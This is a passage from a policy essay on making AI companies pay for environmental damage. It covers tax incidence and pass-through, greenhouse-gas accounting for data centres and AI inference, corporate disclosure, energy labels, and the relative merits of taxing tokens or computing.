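Purchasing rules have more force, because a supplier that ignores them can lose the contract. MiNumEco's *Fiche pratique pour l'Achat Responsable de solutions d'Intelligence Artificielle (IA)* (2025) helps French public bodies write such rules and includes sample contract clauses. It recommends that buyers match the model's size to the need and ask hosts about their energy and water efficiency, the carbon intensity of their electricity and how fully they use their servers. Boris Ruf complains in Project Syndicate that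 the industry tells customers to be frugal while withholding the data they would need. The guide partly answers him, because a government department with a large contract can demand those data even though an individual cannot.

### The casual user, the heavy user and the large deployer

A casual user owes very little. Paying a price that includes the environmental harm would be enough, and where the service is free, the harm is a few dozen cents a year. If the app has a setting that turns off long reasoning, it is worth changing once. Assuming this takes two seconds and the user's time is worth $15 an hour, the avoided damage outweighs the value of that time after about 25 answers. Weighing up every question is not worthwhile, and anyone willing to do more would do better to focus on home heating or on supporting public rules for AI companies.

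Heavy users have a modest duty of care. Someone with Hausfather's usage does about $70 of climate damage a year, so it is reasonable to expect them to send mechanical jobs to smaller models, close sessions when a job is finished and avoid running several agents needlessly. These should be habits, because the savings are too small to justify deliberating over each task. When the agents are doing work for an employer, most of the duty belongs to the employer, who decides which tools and models the staff use.

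Large deployers owe much more, because one of their decisions can affect millions of requests. If a company's 10,000 employees each give agents ten tasks a day, 230 days a year, at 150 Wh per task, they use 3.45 million kWh a year and do about $260,000 of climate damage. Sending half of the tasks to a model that uses a sixth of the energy would avoid about $110,000 of that damage. Buying from a host with electricity as clean as Sweden's could avoid about $240,000, provided this did not just divert clean power from other users. A company of that size can test smaller models, require energy data before signing a contract, and pay somewhat more for cleaner power.

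## If companies are charged, who ends up paying?

A company that owes a new charge can raise its prices, pay its suppliers less or accept a lower profit. Legislators can choose which company owes the charge, but who ends up poorer depends on how buyers and sellers respond and, for AI, on how companies sell their services.

### Why the legal payer often makes no difference

*Tax Incidence and Efficiency Costs of Taxation* (Stantcheva, 2022) gives the example of a 50-cent-a-gallon tax on petrol that costs $1.50 a gallon before the tax. If sellers owe the tax, the pump price rises to $1.80 and they keep $1.30. If buyers owe it, the pump price falls to $1.30 and they pay 50 cents to the government, so a gallon still costs them $1.80. Either way, buyers bear 30 cents of the tax and sellers bear 20.

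In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly each side reacts to price. Economists measure this as elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by 1 per cent. With a demand elasticity of 0.3, a 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by 3 per cent. (Demand elasticities are really negative, but the formula ignores the minus sign.) EconPort, an economics teaching site, gives the buyers' share of a tax as:

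buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In this kind of market, the buyers' share is also the pass-through, the part of the charge that sellers recover through higher prices.

Suppose a batch of AI work sells for $10 and the government adds a $1 charge. With a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of 0.3, the values used in teaching notes from Syracuse University, buyers bear 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or two-thirds, of the charge. They pay 67 cents more, and sellers receive 33 cents less. The market balances because buyers respond to the 6.7 per cent increase by buying 2 per cent less, and sellers respond to the 3.3 per cent decrease by offering 2 per cent less.

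If the demand elasticity is 1.2 instead, the buyers' share is 0.6 ÷ 1.8, or one-third. Buyers pay 33 cents more, sellers lose 67 cents, and sales fall by 4 per cent. When customers can easily cut back, they avoid most of the charge, and it reduces use more.

If "companies, not customers, should pay" means that the owners should bear the cost, charging companies does not guarantee it. Even the part not passed on to customers may not stay with the owners. Stantcheva considers a soda tax in Berkeley, California, on the assumption that customers would shop elsewhere if prices rose. Shops could not raise prices, and they could not cut wages because workers could find jobs in nearby Oakland, so the owners would lose at first. In the long run the owners could invest elsewhere too, and the cost would fall on landowners, because land cannot move. Similarly, if only one county charged data centres,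 local landowners might bear much of the cost.

If the slogan means that companies should change how they run AI, a charge can still work when it leads to higher prices. Faivre and Cen write that a developer might respond to a tax on AI's electricity use by designing models to give shorter answers, replacing parts of the system with more efficient software, or raising the prices it charges deployers. Higher prices can also reduce the damage, because deployers may then use the models less.

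### How strongly AI customers react to prices

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the prices that different hosts charge for the same open model. They estimated a demand elasticity of about 1.1, so a host that raises its price by 10 per cent sells about 11 per cent fewer tokens. But many of the customers it loses switch to another host, which doesn't help the environment. If every host owed the same charge, customers would gain less by switching, and total use would fall by a smaller percentage.

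*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) compared different models and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for the median model version. This may be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture. Both estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch models, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses.

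*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, found that overall demand is inelastic, meaning use changes by a smaller percentage than price. Hobbyists look for cheap models, while companies with critical tasks will pay high prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that demand will become less elastic as more of it comes from business software and from machines that need AI continuously, though it gives no estimates. If that is right, customers will bear a growing share of any charge.

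Supply responds more to a charge over time. A company that has already bought its chips will keep selling computing as long as the price covers the cost of running them, so supply hardly changes at first. Over several years, companies that earn too little will build less. For example, if the demand elasticity is 0.7 and the supply elasticity is 0.1 in the first year, customers bear an eighth of the charge. If the supply elasticity later rises to 5, they bear about seven-eighths.

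### When there are only a few sellers

The formula assumes that no seller is large enough to set the market price, but the AI market is more concentrated than that. In many of the uses that Demirer and colleagues studied, such as programming and marketing, sales were as concentrated as if two or three companies had split the market equally. Zhang and colleagues found that ten model versions accounted for 88 per cent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in the median week.

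*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) shows that even when there are few sellers, or only one, who legally pays a charge doesn't affect who ends up bearing it. But how much of the charge sellers pass on to customers then also depends on how customers' price sensitivity changes as the price rises.

Suppose a single company sells batches of tokens that cost $2 each to produce. If it loses 1,000 sales for each dollar it adds to the price, and nobody will pay $10, its most profitable price is $6. A $1 charge per batch raises that price to $6.50, so customers pay half of the charge. If the demand elasticity is instead 2 at every price, the company earns most by charging twice its costs, so the $1 charge raises its price from $4 to $6. Competing companies with the same production costs would raise their price by exactly $1.

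A company that passes half of a tax on to its customers can still bear more than half of the burden. In the first case, its sales fall from 4,000 batches to 3,500 and its profit falls from $16,000 to $12,250, a loss of $3,750. Its customers lose $1,875. The company loses more than the $3,500 it pays the government in tax because it also loses profitable sales.

Nobody knows which of these patterns fits AI better, so market power could make pass-through lower or higher. Market power also weakens the case for using a charge to discourage paid use. Zhang and colleagues put the median gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of running the model, at 73 per cent. Prices that high already turn away many customers who would have paid enough to cover both the running cost and the environmental damage.

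### What happened in other markets

Companies can first pass on the charge through the price of electricity. The economists Natalia Fabra and Mar Reguant found in 2014 that generators in Spain's wholesale power market passed on almost all of their carbon costs. A data-centre operator that buys power at market prices should therefore expect to pay most of a carbon charge on the power plant.

The results for consumer taxes are more mixed. Stantcheva reports that studies of American cigarette taxes consistently find that sellers pass the full tax on to customers. She also describes work by Benzarti and colleagues, who compared Finnish hairdressers with beauty salons, whose tax rate did not change. Hairdressers passed on only about half of the saving when the government cut value-added tax on haircuts by 14 percentage points in 2007, but almost all of the increase when it reversed the cut in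 2012. AI customers might likewise pay more when a charge begins and see little of the saving if cleaner power later reduces the charge.

These results do not give a pass-through rate for AI. Stolper explains in *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes?* that pass-through depends on supply, demand and competition in each market.

### Prices that stay still

Developers of closed models rarely change a price after launch. Zhang and colleagues found changes in 4.8 per cent of the months in which a version was on sale. Hosts of open models compete more on price and change their prices more often. A charge would therefore reach users of open models sooner, while users of closed models might not pay it until they moved to a new version.

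Even then, customers might not see prices rise. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, a charge worth 1 per cent of the price would delay the fall by about three days.

Some companies may initially pass on none of the charge. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned enough after running costs to cover the falling value of its models, though OpenAI did if its spending on non-paying users is left out. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* suggests developers put growth ahead of short-term profit when they set token prices. A company doing this could absorb a small charge to avoid losing customers. Its investors would then bear the cost, at least until it raised prices.

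When a service is free, a charge on the company gives users even less of a price signal. At 33 cents of climate damage per user a year, a company with a billion users each sending 20 messages a day would owe about $330 million a year. It might show more advertising, reduce the free allowance or charge its paying customers more. It would also have good reason to make the model more efficient, because halving the energy per message would save it $165 million a year. For free services, it does matter who is legally charged, because users would have a reason to send fewer messages only if they had to pay for each one.

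Under a flat subscription, customers can bear the whole cost and still have no reason to use less. Zeke Hausfather's heavy use of AI agents does about $70 of climate damage a year. Suppose one in ten of a company's subscribers uses agents that heavily, and the rest each send 20 chat messages a day. If the company spreads the charge evenly, each subscription rises by about 61 cents a month. Light users then pay about 22 times the damage they cause, while heavy users pay about a tenth of theirs. Some subscriptions include a monthly computing budget, and Toulouse School of Economics notes that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, lets users exceed theirs for a fixed price per request. Only people who reach the limit pay for extra requests.

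Long contracts delay pass-through between companies. Suppose a developer has agreed to rent computing from an operator at a fixed price for five years, and the government starts charging the operator in the second year. The operator bears the cost until the contract ends, unless the contract lets it add new taxes to the bill. If the government charges the developer instead, the developer bears the cost. The textbook result, that the split doesn't depend on which company is charged, applies again when they negotiate the next contract, because both will take the charge into account.

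### Who owes, who loses and who changes course

People arguing about who should pay often confuse liability, burden and incentive. The liable party owes the money to the government. The burden falls on whoever is poorer after prices and contracts adjust. Anyone who can save money by causing less damage has an incentive to do so. If a company is charged for the damage its free chatbot causes, the company is liable, but its investors or paying customers may bear the burden. Only the company has an incentive to reduce the damage from each message.

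An upstream charge can therefore have a large effect even if customers notice nothing. The table compares options for an operator choosing where to build a data centre and how to power it. The damage figures for ordinary grid power are Muller's estimates, which combine climate and local air damage. The electricity prices and the damage figures for the wind option are assumptions. The wind option includes some grid power for calm days, and nobody would have built the wind farm without the contract.

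| Option | Electricity price per kWh | Damage per kWh | Cost if the operator pays for the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, ordinary grid power | 6 cents | 15.2 cents | 21.2 cents |
| Oregon, ordinary grid power | 8 cents | 6.6 cents | 14.6 cents |
| Iowa, mostly new wind power | 9 cents | 3 cents | 12 cents |

Ordinary power in Iowa is the operator's cheapest option when there is no charge. A charge equal to the damage makes it the most expensive option and wind power in Iowa the cheapest. Choosing wind cuts the damage by 80 per cent. If the operator could not get wind power, it would build in Oregon.

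The operator's costs rise from 6 to 12 cents per kWh, with half of the increase going to wind power and half to the remaining charge. If the operator and the developer both pass on the full increase, an agent task that uses 150 Wh costs 0.9 cents more. Such a task costs about $2 at the token prices Couch used, so the price rises by about half a per cent. With a demand elasticity of 0.7, customers would cut their use by about a third of a per cent, so almost all of the environmental gain comes from the operator's choice of power.

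Faivre and Cen think a downstream charge makes most sense when demand is elastic and customers have less harmful alternatives, and an upstream charge when the harm arises in production. Most of the damage from AI's electricity use depends on how companies produce the power, and the evidence so far suggests total demand is not very elastic. Both points favour charging upstream, as long as the charge falls when the damage does.

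Whoever chooses the power must also bear some of the charge, or at least fear losing business because of it. If the contract lets the operator pass on the full charge, the operator could keep buying ordinary power in Iowa and bill the developer for all 15.2 cents. The developer would then pay for the operator's choice, which it could not change until the contract ended and it could move its work elsewhere.

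## What must be measured and disclosed before anyone can be charged?

A charge for environmental damage requires a measured quantity to multiply by a price. To charge a data-centre operator for carbon dioxide, a government needs the operator's electricity meter readings and the emissions from generating that electricity. Charging for each answer requires much more data, because the electricity has to be divided among models and requests.

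Most large companies already count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules overseen by the non-profits World Resources Institute and World Business Council for Sustainable Development. These accounts are the natural starting point for a charge, but the rules allow overlaps and choices that would greatly affect what each company owed.

### One request in several sets of books

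The Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits itself, for example from backup generators. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity, heat and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products. The first Scope 3 category is purchased goods and services.

The shop customer's question about a late parcel therefore appears in several companies' accounts:

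| Company | Data centre on grid power | Data centre with its own gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant owner | Scope 1 | (no separate plant) |
| Data-centre operator | Scope 2 | Scope 1 |
| Developer renting the computing | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| Shop that deploys the model | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |

A developer that runs its own data centres takes the operator's row. The customer keeps no accounts.

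Llopis-Garcia (2026) points out in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* that a supplier's Scope 1 and 2 emissions are meant to be counted again in its customer's Scope 3, so that the customer has a reason to care about them. But a charge must apply to only one row of the table, or the government would collect more than once for the same kilogram of emissions.

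Google's parent company, Alphabet, rents space in other firms' data centres. It counts the electricity for its own servers there as Scope 2 and the electricity for cooling and other building overheads as Scope 3, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. A charge on Scope 2 alone would miss the overheads unless the landlord paid the charge on them.

### Two totals for the same electricity

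Companies must report Scope 2 emissions using two methods. The location-based method uses the local grid's average, and the market-based method gives credit for clean-power contracts. Google's published figure for a median Gemini prompt, 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, is market-based. (Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) The prompt uses 0.24 Wh, which at 94 grams per kWh produces 0.023 grams, and Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. At the location-based rate of 345 grams per kWh, the same electricity produces 0.083 grams, bringing the total to 0.09 grams, three times the published figure. AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) gives the same total.

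The gap is wider for the whole company. Alphabet's Scope 2 emissions in 2025 were 15.1 million tonnes under the location-based method and 2.8 million under the market-based method. At $190 a tonne, the charge would be about $2.9 billion on the first figure and about $535 million on the second. Dividing each total by the company's energy use gives roughly 344 and 64 grams per kWh. The location-based rate hardly changed from 2024, while the market-based rate fell by about a third, so that fall came almost entirely from Google's contracts.

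The contracts also work unevenly, cutting Alphabet's reported Scope 2 emissions by 93 per cent in North America but by only 16 per cent in the Asia-Pacific region. Alphabet still reports that it obtained 100 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources in 2025, because it compares its total renewable purchases worldwide with its total consumption over the year. In a letter challenging similar claims by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, the Montana Department of Justice (2025) called the method "environmental accounting gimmicks".

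That complaint is fair about the slogan but too harsh on the contracts, some of which help finance new wind and solar farms. Buyers in Europe can at least use published figures for the grid power left after other companies have claimed their share. Such figures are mostly missing outside Europe, and Ernst & Young warns in its report that two companies may count the same clean electricity.

NewClimate Institute (2026), a research group, found that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft also use market-based figures for their suppliers' emissions, which fall under Scope 3, although the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's current guidelines call for location-based figures there. The reductions reported at chip factories may therefore not reflect any actual fall in emissions.

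### Matching by the year or by the hour

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours by day and 100 by night, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its owner buys 200 megawatt-hours of solar power. Today's rules let companies match purchases to use over a whole year, so the owner reports market-based emissions of zero. If purchases had to match use hour by hour, the solar power could cover at most the daytime use, and the owner would report at least 40 tonnes. The location-based figure is 80 tonnes under either rule.

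The Protocol's governing board consulted on an hourly rule for large organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. The proposal would also require the clean power to come from somewhere that could plausibly deliver it to the user. Support was low, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), which covers nearly 1,100 responses. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 per cent of them, so the result reflects the views of those who would have to do the accounting more than the merits of the idea. Campaign groups and academics were split.

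The large technology companies are split too. Google has aimed since 2020 to run on carbon-free power every hour, and in 2025 it began using hourly certificates for its claims, as Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, November 2026) describes Google's plans to expand their use. Net Zero Compare lists both Google and Microsoft as supporters of more detailed accounting. Amazon and Meta have backed a rival proposal, the Emissions First Partnership, which NewClimate Institute (2024) considers a loosening of the existing rules. In April 2026, more than 60 companies, including Amazon and Apple, asked the Protocol to make parts of the new rules optional (Insurance Journal, 2026).

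The best argument against hourly matching is its cost. In *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, Nellissery and Todea (2026) estimate that it would raise the cost of long-term power contracts by 98 to 139 per cent. They write for an organisation that represents Canadian buyers of renewable power. Annual matching already covers about 40 per cent of hours, and each further hour costs more to cover than the last. At that cost, some companies might stop buying clean power altogether.

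Matthew Brander, a researcher and former member of the Protocol's working group, told Insurance Journal that the present rules let companies claim electricity they could not physically have used. The solar example shows that he is right. But the surplus solar power at midday may displace gas elsewhere on the grid, so 40 tonnes is not a reliable measure of the owner's effect on the climate either. Michael Gillenwater, another working-group member, criticised annual matching but doubted that the hourly rule would help, because the amount of new clean capacity that gets built matters most. That amount is the right test for a charge, whichever hour the power arrives.

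In July 2026, the board sent the proposal back for more work and asked for several alternative methods. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) forecast a second consultation before the end of the year and a finished standard in 2027. Nellissery and Todea, writing three weeks later, expected the next consultation no earlier than the second quarter of 2027. For now, annual matching remains the rule.

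Amazon has since chosen a different measure, emissions per megawatt-hour. *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the company promised in November to cut this figure by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030. Amazon has not disclosed the starting value. If its electricity use tripled over that period, it could meet the target while its emissions from electricity rose by 5 per cent.

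### How one answer gets its share

Once an operator knows its total emissions, somebody still has to assign part of them to each answer. This is easy for emissions from the electricity that chips use while working on a request. But emissions from training, idle machines and hardware are shared across many answers, and every way of dividing them involves a choice.

Training emissions happen once, so the usual method divides them by everything the model produces in its lifetime. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that the French developer Mistral put the emissions from training its Large 2 model at 20,400 tonnes. Each answer's share would be about 2 grams if the model gives 10 billion answers in its lifetime, or 0.2 grams if it gives 100 billion. Nobody knows the right number until the model is retired, and the method makes a popular model look cleaner than an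 unpopular one with the same training emissions.

Llopis-Garcia includes only the final training runs. Developers also run many experiments that lead to no product, and he reports those separately because they can't be assigned to any single model. Counting all development would make his total for a mid-sized model 1.5 to 2.9 times as large. A charge on each message can leave out training, but a company's annual accounts must include it.

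Both Google and Llopis-Garcia spread the electricity used by idle machines over the service's requests. For hardware, the accountant divides the emissions from making a server by the work it does before it is replaced. Google's hardware emissions are 0.010 grams, which is about 30 per cent of its 0.03-gram total but only 11 per cent of the location-based total of 0.09 grams, because the location-based total includes more emissions from electricity. Llopis-Garcia estimates just 2.8 per cent for hardware, plus 1.3 per cent for constructing the data centre.

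Tokens need to be weighted by type. Llopis-Garcia counts a fresh input token as 0.3 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05. With these weights, a million tokens in roughly the proportions of Zeke Hausfather's log of agent use (960,000 cached, 36,000 fresh and 4,000 output) count as about 63,000 output tokens, with three-quarters of that coming from the cache. Halving the weight for cached tokens would cut the agent's estimated footprint by more than a third, but would not change the estimate for a chat answer with no cache. A charge per token would have the same uncertainty.

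The engineering side of this problem has a standard. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group, has ratified a method called SCI for AI, short for Software Carbon Intensity. More than 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, took part in the workshops behind it, according to Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*. It extends an international standard for software, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, whose formula is:

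score = (energy × carbon intensity of the electricity + hardware emissions) ÷ units of work

For the median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh times 0.345 grams per Wh, plus 0.010 grams, gives about 0.09 grams.

SCI for AI calls for two scores. The provider score covers developing, training and deploying the model, and the consumer score covers the emissions from running and monitoring it. Keeping them separate stops a developer from using efficient answers to hide high training emissions, or the reverse. The labels are a little misleading as a guide to responsibility, because the shop can lower its consumer score by choosing another model, but that score depends mostly on the developer's design and the operator's power supply. Both scores are also rates, like Amazon's target, so they can fall while total emissions rise.

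### What a customer can put in its own accounts

A shop that wants to report its AI use has little data to work with. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer a tool that shows cloud customers their share of emissions, but as of October 2026 none broke down AI use by model. Google's tool lists the Gemini interface as a separate product, while Amazon's groups everything beyond a few basic services under "Other".

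Many companies therefore estimate their emissions by multiplying their spending by an average for the whole computing sector. Llopis-Garcia cites a factor of 0.118 kg per euro, so €10,000 of tokens becomes 1.2 tonnes whichever model the company used and wherever it ran. He finds that the method overstates emissions by 1.7 to 12.3 times compared with his own estimate. It also rewards cutting spending rather than emissions, since a customer who switched to cheaper tokens from a coal-powered data centre would report a smaller footprint.

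His alternative starts from whatever the customer's bill contains. A figure from the supplier would be best, but no major supplier yet provides one that is specific to the customer and independently checked. Token counts are the next best option, followed by messages or the number of staff with accounts, and then spending. Emissions vary up to twelvefold between classes of model and ninefold between regions, so knowing the class of model and the region matters more than refining any other part of the estimate.

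He estimates that a 200-person firm with ordinary use causes 8.5 kg of emissions a year, or about $1.60 of climate damage. Fifty programmers using coding agents cause 2.1 tonnes with a mid-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a top one, or about $400 and $1,600 of damage. He has not tested the method against metered energy, and most published estimates for comparable models are higher than his. Even if the firm's emissions were several times higher, calculating them would cost more than the damage they cause. It makes more sense for a handful of providers to measure once and print the result on each invoice.

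No provider could measure and disclose the environmental impact of every copy of an open model. Raza and colleagues propose voluntary records for these models, which would list the hardware, training time, grid, water use and parent model, and flag estimated or missing data. Public dashboards would total the records. The researchers suggest that letting people look up existing versions would avoid 15 to 30 per cent of redundant computing, but that range comes from a scenario they constructed. The people with the most wasteful projects also have the least reason to contribute records.

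### What the companies publish

Bahi searched for published energy figures in late October 2026 and found per-answer disclosures from only three developers, which did not include Anthropic, Meta or xAI. His search was selective, so he could have missed one.

| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | One 400-token answer | "Average" prompt |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | None given | 0.34 Wh |
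| Carbon dioxide equivalent | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | None given |
| Water | 0.26 mL | 45 mL | 0.3 mL |
| Method | Published in detail | Life-cycle analysis | None given |

Mistral's carbon figure is nearly 40 times Google's and its water figure more than 170 times, but the companies measured different things, so the figures are not evidence that Mistral is the dirtier company. Mistral worked with the French environment agency, ADEME, and the consultancy Carbone 4 on a life-cycle analysis, which normally follows a product from raw materials to disposal. Google's water figure covers only cooling at its data centres. Its carbon figure is market-based, and the gap in carbon falls to about twelvefold if the location-based figure is used instead. Mistral's answer may also be longer than Google's typical one, but the lengths can't be compared because Google does not publish a token count.

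OpenAI's numbers come from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not explain what they include. They resemble Google's, which makes them believable, but nobody can check them, so a regulator could not base a charge on them.

Google's method is the most useful of the three because another company could copy it, but its results are dated. In mid-2026, Google was still citing the analysis from May 2025, with a note that nobody had independently verified it. The company's overall emissions get more scrutiny. Ernst & Young reviewed Alphabet's totals for 2025 and found nothing that needed correcting, though it gave only limited assurance, which involves far less checking than a full audit.

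Company totals are more useful than per-answer figures for judging the trend. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google's electricity use rose by 37 per cent in 2025 while its reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 2 per cent. Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions fell from 456,000 tonnes in 2020 to 259,000 in 2024, according to Internet Policy Review's *Not greenwashing, but still…*, which argues that location-based figures for both companies show a different trend.

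People often say that AI developers have become less open about their models' environmental impact. The usual source is *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), by Sasha Luccioni, Boris Gamazaychikov and colleagues, which Google researchers cite. The team sorted Epoch AI's list of notable models by whether their developers had published environmental data. The share with direct disclosure peaked at about one in ten in 2022 and then declined. The team also found that 84 per cent of the tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter in May 2025 went through models with no environmental disclosure. The decline is real, but disclosure was never common, and much of it covered training. Hardly any developers have ever disclosed how much energy it takes to run their models once trained.

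### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". It is unclear whether that includes the energy consumed when the model is used. Llopis-Garcia thinks the phrase mainly refers to training, because it appears in a passage about the development process, right after the items on training time and computing power. But the phrase itself has no such limit, and elsewhere in the Act the legislators specified training when they meant only that. The European Commission could settle the question by specifying how to measure energy consumption. A package of amendments in July 2026 did not change the provision.

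Training is the more natural reading. The answer has limited effect on customers, because developers are required to show the documentation only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities.

The EU describes its 2024 reporting rule for data centres as the first phase of a common rating scheme. The rule covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. Figures for individual sites are confidential, and only national and EU totals are made public. A government could use the site figures to calculate a charge, but a shop choosing a hosting provider could not see them.

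Under the EU's sustainability reporting law, companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover must report every significant category of Scope 3 emissions if climate change is material to their business. From the 2027 financial year, revised standards call for them to show purchased cloud computing and data-centre services separately, where applicable. Large customers will then need emissions figures from their AI suppliers.

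California passed a similar law in 2023, which requires companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, eventually including Scope 3. The law covers the biggest developers and operators, but it requires only company-wide totals. Raza and colleagues note that neither the European nor the Californian rules require emissions figures for training a particular model. The rules don't require a figure for each answer either, so a company could comply with all these laws without telling a customer how much energy a task used.

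### Would a label change anyone's behaviour?

Some researchers would like AI models to carry energy labels, as fridges do. The AI Energy Score, by Luccioni and Gamazaychikov, tests mainly open models on standard tasks using the same type of chip and awards stars for low energy use. Its second version found that reasoning raised energy use about 30-fold on average.

The stars are a limited guide to energy use in practice because the test runs one request at a time, while commercial services process many together. For the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one benchmark implies about 1.7 Wh per prompt and another, with more realistic batches, about 0.3 Wh. The ranking may still be right even if the amounts are wrong. But no one can test closed models without their developers' cooperation, and a model's label doesn't show whether the electricity comes from Iowa or Oregon.

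An experiment with air conditioner labels suggests that the missing location could matter. The economists Lucas Davis and Gilbert Metcalf showed American shoppers online labels that gave either national average running costs, as the official labels do, or costs for the shopper's own state. People who saw the local figures did not spend more on efficiency overall, but more of that spending came from places where electricity was expensive and summers were hot.

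Car buyers responded less. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave some of them detailed information about fuel costs before they bought, partly at dealerships, and it had no measurable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars they chose. Those buyers had their own money at stake, but a chatbot user on a free plan saves nothing by picking the efficient model, so conscience is the user's only reason to act on a label.

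The large effect of energy disclosure in Klesel and Messer's experiment is a poor guide to its effect in ordinary use, because participants in an experiment have little to lose from a weaker answer.

Labels may influence manufacturers more than consumers. European fridges became so much more efficient that in 2021 the EU had to replace its A+, A++ and A+++ grades with a new scale from A to G. It is hard to say how much the label contributed, because minimum standards were removing the worst models from sale over the same years. The most likely readers of an AI label are purchasing departments and rival developers, who can act on a number that most users would ignore.

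### The trade-secret objection

Companies have real reasons to keep these figures private. A developer that published its energy use per token alongside its price would help rivals estimate its profit margin and perhaps the size of its model. Rivals could also divide its total energy use by its energy use per prompt to work out how many prompts it handles. Alphabet already merges two Scope 3 categories, capital goods and the use of sold products, into a single figure of 9 million tonnes "for business confidentiality purposes".

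The objection is weaker against some kinds of disclosure than others. Google published an energy breakdown for its median prompt without giving the number of prompts or the size of the model, so a company can release useful figures without revealing everything. It could publish a range for each model, update it every few months, and let an auditor see the underlying measurements. Exact figures could go to a regulator in confidence, as the AI Act's documentation does. Rivals can already estimate a good deal from a model's speed and price, so secrecy mainly keeps the information from customers and regulators.

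Charging an operator for its emissions would require it to disclose even less. The government would need to know how much electricity each site used, where the power came from and how much fuel the site burned. Utilities already meter the electricity for billing, and none of this information shows which models ran at a site or how efficient they were.

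## Should a tax fall on carbon, electricity, computing or tokens?

A government that wants AI companies to pay for environmental damage could tax the tokens a customer uses, the computing a developer buys, the electricity a data centre draws or the carbon dioxide a power plant emits. Faivre and Cen compare the first three and leave the choice to policymakers, but they argue that a tax meant to discourage harm should be tied as closely as possible to the activity that causes it. For climate damage, that favours taxing the power plant's emissions. The other taxes matter most where there is no carbon price or the existing one covers too little of the damage.

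### Tokens

Developers already count tokens for billing, so a token tax would be easy to collect from paying customers. In Faivre and Cen's version, the customer owes the tax and the developer can collect it for the government, as a shop does with sales tax. Deployers would have a reason to shorten their standing instructions and stop agents from rereading long histories.

Tokens, however, are a poor measure of harm. If a 400-token chat exchange uses 0.34 Wh, a tax equal to its climate damage would be about 6.5 cents per million tokens. Zeke Hausfather's average agent prompt used 2.9 million tokens, most of them cache reads that take little energy. At the same rate, the tax on that prompt would be 19 cents, for about 1.1 cents of damage. Separate rates for cached, fresh and written tokens would help, but nobody outside the AI companies knows what the rate for cached tokens should be.

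The right rate for a token tax would also change quickly. The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, so a tax fixed at the start of that year could have been dozens of times too high by the end. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly use on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. A fixed tax per token would have collected 68 times as much from that marketplace each week by the end of that period, regardless of how much electricity was used.

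A token tax also wouldn't reward cleaner power, because the tax would be the same on a token generated with Polish coal as on one generated with Swedish hydropower. A developer could cut its tax bill by redesigning its tokens so that each covered more text.

Faivre and Cen's main objection is that a token tax misses most of the work of developing models. This is less of a problem if the tax is meant to cover only use, but the damage from training would then need a separate charge. Missing in-house use is a more serious flaw. Google bills nobody for tokens when it puts an AI summary above its search results. A company that runs an open model on its own servers has no seller to collect the tax, and Faivre and Cen expect some firms to switch to computing that avoids metered access.

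### Computing

The second option is a tax on renting time on a data centre's servers. The developer or other customer would owe the tax, and the operator could collect it. It would cover training models as well as using them, and would encourage customers to get more work out of each hour they rent.

Faivre and Cen think a tax set as a percentage of the price may be more natural than a fixed charge per hour, because some computing is worth more. That is a good reason if the tax is meant to raise money, but not if it is meant to reduce pollution. Suppose two chips each draw one kilowatt. The newer one rents for $4 an hour and finishes four jobs in that time, while the older one rents for $1 and finishes one and a quarter. A percentage tax would be higher per job on the newer chip, even though it uses less than a third as much electricity per job.

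| | Newer chip | Older chip |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per job | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| Electricity per job | 0.25 kWh | 0.8 kWh |
| Climate damage per job | 1.9 cents | 6.1 cents |
| 5 per cent tax on the rent, per job | 5 cents | 4 cents |
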